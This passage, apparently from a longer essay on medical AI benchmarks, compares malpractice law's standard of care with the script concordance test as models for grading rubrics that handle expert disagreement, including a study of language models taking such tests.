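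Hall reasons that a patient has to prove the doctor met no acceptable standard, and there is often more than one. Meeting any of them is therefore a good defense, while failing to meet one proves little. Hall adds that guidelines often describe ideal care rather than the minimum. Courts already treat drug labels this way. Following the label is good evidence of proper care, but prescribing off-label isn't negligence in itself. The benchmark checks that rejected ivacaftor for the woman with pancreatitis applied the label more strictly than a court would.

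In *A Bridge Too Far*, Stewart and Peck (2025), who have both represented plaintiffs, object that the rule lets defendants use guidelines to defend themselves but doesn't let patients use them in the same way to prove negligence. They add that guidelines conflict with one another, that some have authors with conflicts of interest, and that a few seem designed to protect their authors' profession from lawsuits. Hall replies that patients can still rebut a guideline, and that experts whom lawyers pick for a trial have the same faults. Hall's reply answers the charge that the rule is conclusive, but not the concern about guideline quality. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a 2025 summary in the medical journal *JAMA*, also notes that the restatement leaves open how courts should deal with weak guidelines.

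Hall concedes that the rule rests more on general principles than on past cases, and as of February 2026 the institute had not published its final text. Hall also cites a trial, described by Daniel Merenstein in 2004, in which the jury rejected several national guidelines that advised caution about a blood test for prostate cancer. A guideline can therefore differ from the legal standard of care, so a rubric author who cites one hasn't necessarily captured the other.

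### When a criterion is stricter than the standard of care

The constructed rubric for the 62-year-old man with a stent and an ejection fraction of 58 percent gave 7 points for recommending a beta-blocker and deducted 6 for advising against one. An English court would ask whether a responsible body of cardiologists would withhold the drug, and whether their reasons are sound. The pooled trials and the Australian guideline make both easy to show. In Pennsylvania, the doctor would have to show that a considerable number of cardiologists agree. Investigators from the trials could probably help establish that. Under the restatement, the American guideline alone wouldn't prove negligence.

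The doctor would probably not be negligent under any of these rules, yet the answer loses 13 of 27 points. A criterion that accepts only one course of action can be stricter than the standard of care it is meant to encode. If the patient's ejection fraction were 35 percent, the doctor would struggle to find a responsible body of medical opinion that supports withholding the drug, or a logical case for doing so, and the deduction would match the law much better.

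A rubric may be stricter than malpractice law, which sets only a minimum standard. A benchmark that gave full marks to every answer that wasn't negligent couldn't tell an excellent answer from a barely adequate one, and a developer might reasonably want the safest dose or the clearest explanation. But this justifies only criteria that separate better care from worse, not a choice between two courses of action when informed experts can't agree which is better.

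Rubrics could adopt the restatement's asymmetry quite directly. An answer that follows any relevant, authoritative guideline would earn the points for that line, while an answer that departs from one would lose points only if the rubric's author could show that no competent peer would accept it. In the constructed rubric, this rule would remove the 6-point deduction at 58 percent and keep it at 35 percent. It would also require the author to find the alternatives, which the author is better placed to do than a grader comparing one answer with one line.

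Courts also rely on graders who aren't experts. Jurors can't judge for themselves whether a tourniquet was on too long, just as a small language model can't easily judge whether a trial applies to a patient. Peters reports that doctors win 70 to 80 percent of the jury trials that independent medical reviewers consider toss-ups, and about half of those that the reviewers think the patient should have won. When jurors are unsure, they seem to side with the doctor. A grader with the same tendency would rarely penalize a valid minority answer, but it would also pass many bad answers.

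### The script concordance test

Medical educators have tried to quantify minority opinion. The script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues developed in Canada, assesses how people reason about uncertain cases. Its name refers to "illness scripts", the organized knowledge that doctors are thought to build up with experience about how a disease usually looks. For each item, test-takers read a short case and a hypothesis, then get a new piece of information and judge how it changes the hypothesis.

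Here is an invented test item. An 87-year-old has swollen ankles, and you suspect her heart failure is getting worse. You then learn she takes diltiazem. Does this make worsening heart failure a much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), equally likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2) cause of the swelling?

The examiners don't decide the right answer. They give the item to a panel of experienced doctors and count the replies. If *n* is the number of panelists who chose an option, the credit for that option is

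$$\text{credit}_k = \frac{n_k}{\max_j n_j}$$

Suppose that six of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2.

| Option | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| −1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

A student who agrees with the three panelists earns half a point, where an ordinary multiple-choice test would give nothing. If all ten panelists took the item as examinees and repeated their answers, they would average only 0.77 points, so a score on a script concordance test isn't a percentage of correct answers.

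### Criticisms and replies

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to Validity in the Use and Interpretation of Script Concordance Test Scores*, concluded that this way of scoring can't be recommended. They objected, among other things, that the key can reward contradictory answers. Suppose five experts say a finding makes a diagnosis more likely, four say less likely and one says it makes no difference. These answers earn credits of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. A finding can't make the same diagnosis both more and less likely for a given patient, so at least one of the two highest-scoring answers is wrong, yet the answer halfway between them earns far less than either.

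They also found that studies of the test's reliability had mostly ignored the panel as a source of error. A different panel, or the same panel on another day, might produce a different key. In the ten-expert example, if one expert moves from −1 to 0, the credit for 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the medicine and the student's answer are the same.

Lineberry and colleagues' most damaging result came from reanalyzing an earlier test, on which examinees could have raised their scores greatly by never choosing either end of the scale. Panels choose the ends less often than the middle, so extreme answers earn less on average. Someone who answered 0, the midpoint, to every item would have outscored most of the people who took the test as intended.

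Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2013) defended the method in *Scoring the Script Concordance Test*, arguing that experienced doctors legitimately differ in uncertain cases and that a key with one right answer would hide this. Their defense is fair for items that ask what to do, because two doctors can sensibly choose different treatments, but weaker for items that ask whether a finding makes a diagnosis more or less likely. As a practical remedy for the tricks, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2018) proposed balancing the test so that the panel's most common answers fall at the ends of the scale as well as in the middle.

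In *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) gave ten Argentine gastroenterologists 15 cases they had answered as panelists nine months earlier, to examine the reasoning behind their answers. Their new answers agreed only modestly with their old ones (a weighted kappa of 0.33). In a fifth of instances, they would not normally have considered the proposed action. Some differences between the doctors came from the resources available where each worked. After reading the other experts' reasons, they changed their preferred answer in 20 percent of instances. A scoring key built from their first answers had included some real differences of opinion, but also lapses, questions that didn't fit their practice and views they changed once they had read the others' reasoning.

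### Language models take the test

McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) gave script concordance tests to ten language models in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (*NEJM AI*). They assembled 750 questions from ten tests used in several countries and specialties, and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 67.8 percent of the available credit, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1 percent. The models generally matched or outperformed the students but scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

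The models chose −2 and +2 too often and seldom answered 0. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, and suggest that training models to reason at length may make them less flexible about uncertain evidence. Both may be true, but the scoring penalizes these habits regardless of medical skill, so some of the gap between models and physicians could come from response style. Calculating the score for answering 0 every time would help show how much. All of these models have since been replaced, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

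The study shows that a benchmark's answer key can include disagreement among experts, though most medical benchmarks leave it out. The study can't show whether a model that departed from the panel had a good reason, because models answer only with a number.

### Comparing the two as models for rubrics

Suppose a panel of ten cardiologists splits 6, 3 and 1 over what to do for a patient. The courts, the script concordance test and a rubric that accepts only one course of action would differ in how they treat the three views.

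| Rule | View of the six | View of the three | View of the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion with one accepted course | Full credit | None | None |
| Bolam, with the Bolitho limit | Acceptable if logical | Acceptable if logical | Acceptable only if a responsible body outside the panel shares it and it is logical |
| *Jones v. Chidester* | Acceptable | Probably acceptable | Not acceptable without proof of many more supporters |
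| Script concordance test | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Malpractice law's threshold suits rubrics better than the script concordance test's sliding scale. If three panelists choose a defensible answer and six choose another, the test gives the first answer half credit, but having half as many supporters doesn't make it half as good. Proportional credit measures popularity, which is only a rough guide to whether a treatment is sound. It also does little to protect minority answers in training. Under group relative policy optimization, an answer that scores 0.5 alongside three that score 1 has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had scored 0. A policy trained on these scores would learn to give the panel's most common answer every time. If both answers met a threshold, they would score the same and the reward would favor neither.

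Any threshold for expert support depends on which experts are asked. Pennsylvania's standard refers to recognized and respected professionals in the doctor's own area, and the restatement's refers to similar providers in similar circumstances. In the mammogram dispute, a panel of radiologists and a panel of internists might each find a different schedule indefensible. A rubric author who borrowed the legal approach would have to decide which specialty should judge the answer. The restatement also allows for local resources, so a rubric based on it could accept an answer that suits a clinic without a scanner. In the script concordance test, whoever recruits the panel chooses which experts count, and the score doesn't show that choice.

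A script concordance panel is more likely than a court to miss a minority opinion, because a defendant can search the whole profession for support. Gagnon, Charlin and colleagues (2005) found that a panel needs at least ten members and gains little beyond twenty. That may be enough to rank students reliably, but panels of this size can still miss uncommon opinions. If one specialist in ten holds a view, a random panel of ten will miss it 35 percent of the time, and a panel of twenty 12 percent. Like a defendant, a rubric's author could look beyond the panel, to trials and foreign guidelines.

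Malpractice law and the script concordance test also differ in whether they require reasons. Bolitho requires the opinion to have a logical basis, though judges seldom reject an opinion for lacking one. Pennsylvania law requires experts to explain why they think enough colleagues agree. The script concordance test requires no reasons, so a student who guesses the most common answer scores higher than one who reasons carefully to the second most common. If the test used the beta-blocker question, a student who withheld the drug because the man's heart pumps normally would get the same credit as one who withheld it because they thought heart drugs were addictive.

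A reasonable way to combine these approaches would be to have experts decide which courses are acceptable and then credit an answer only if it justifies the one it chooses. Drawing on a literature search, a panel would list the courses that a responsible group of specialists would defend for the patient, each worth the same number of points. To earn those points, an answer would have to give a reason that fits the patient, as in the criterion that accepts either course for the 62-year-old. The reason would be as difficult to grade as it is under that criterion.

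### Answers that no expert holds yet

In the script concordance test, an option that no panelist chose earns zero, however good the argument for it. Malpractice law is nearly as strict: concurring in the Pennsylvania case, Justice McDermott wrote that an "isolated expert" can't rely on a personal belief against the experience of the rest of medicine. The restatement allows new literature to count early, but other professionals must still regard the care as competent.

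This caution makes sense for a court because the patient has already been treated, often without knowing that the doctor's idea was new, and a doctor with an untested idea can propose a trial. *McCulloch* gives another reason to judge doctors by the opinion of their time, which is that they can't foresee how a court will later assess competing experts.

Benchmark answers are not used to treat patients, so developers can consider unusual ones without putting anyone at risk. Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI should eventually help write guidelines, not just read them, and that treating human opinion as the truth makes it hard to recognize a system that has surpassed every expert. The courts and the script concordance test can't solve that problem because both use existing expert opinion as the standard. Grading against patient outcomes could solve it for questions where outcomes exist.

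For the rest, a developer could leave unlisted answers that come with a checkable argument out of the score and show them to specialists. The arguments might sometimes change the specialists' minds, since the Argentine gastroenterologists changed one answer in five after reading someone else's reasons. The rubric's author could then add any answer the specialists came to accept. The other answers would remain unproven, and it would be premature to train a model to give them to patients.
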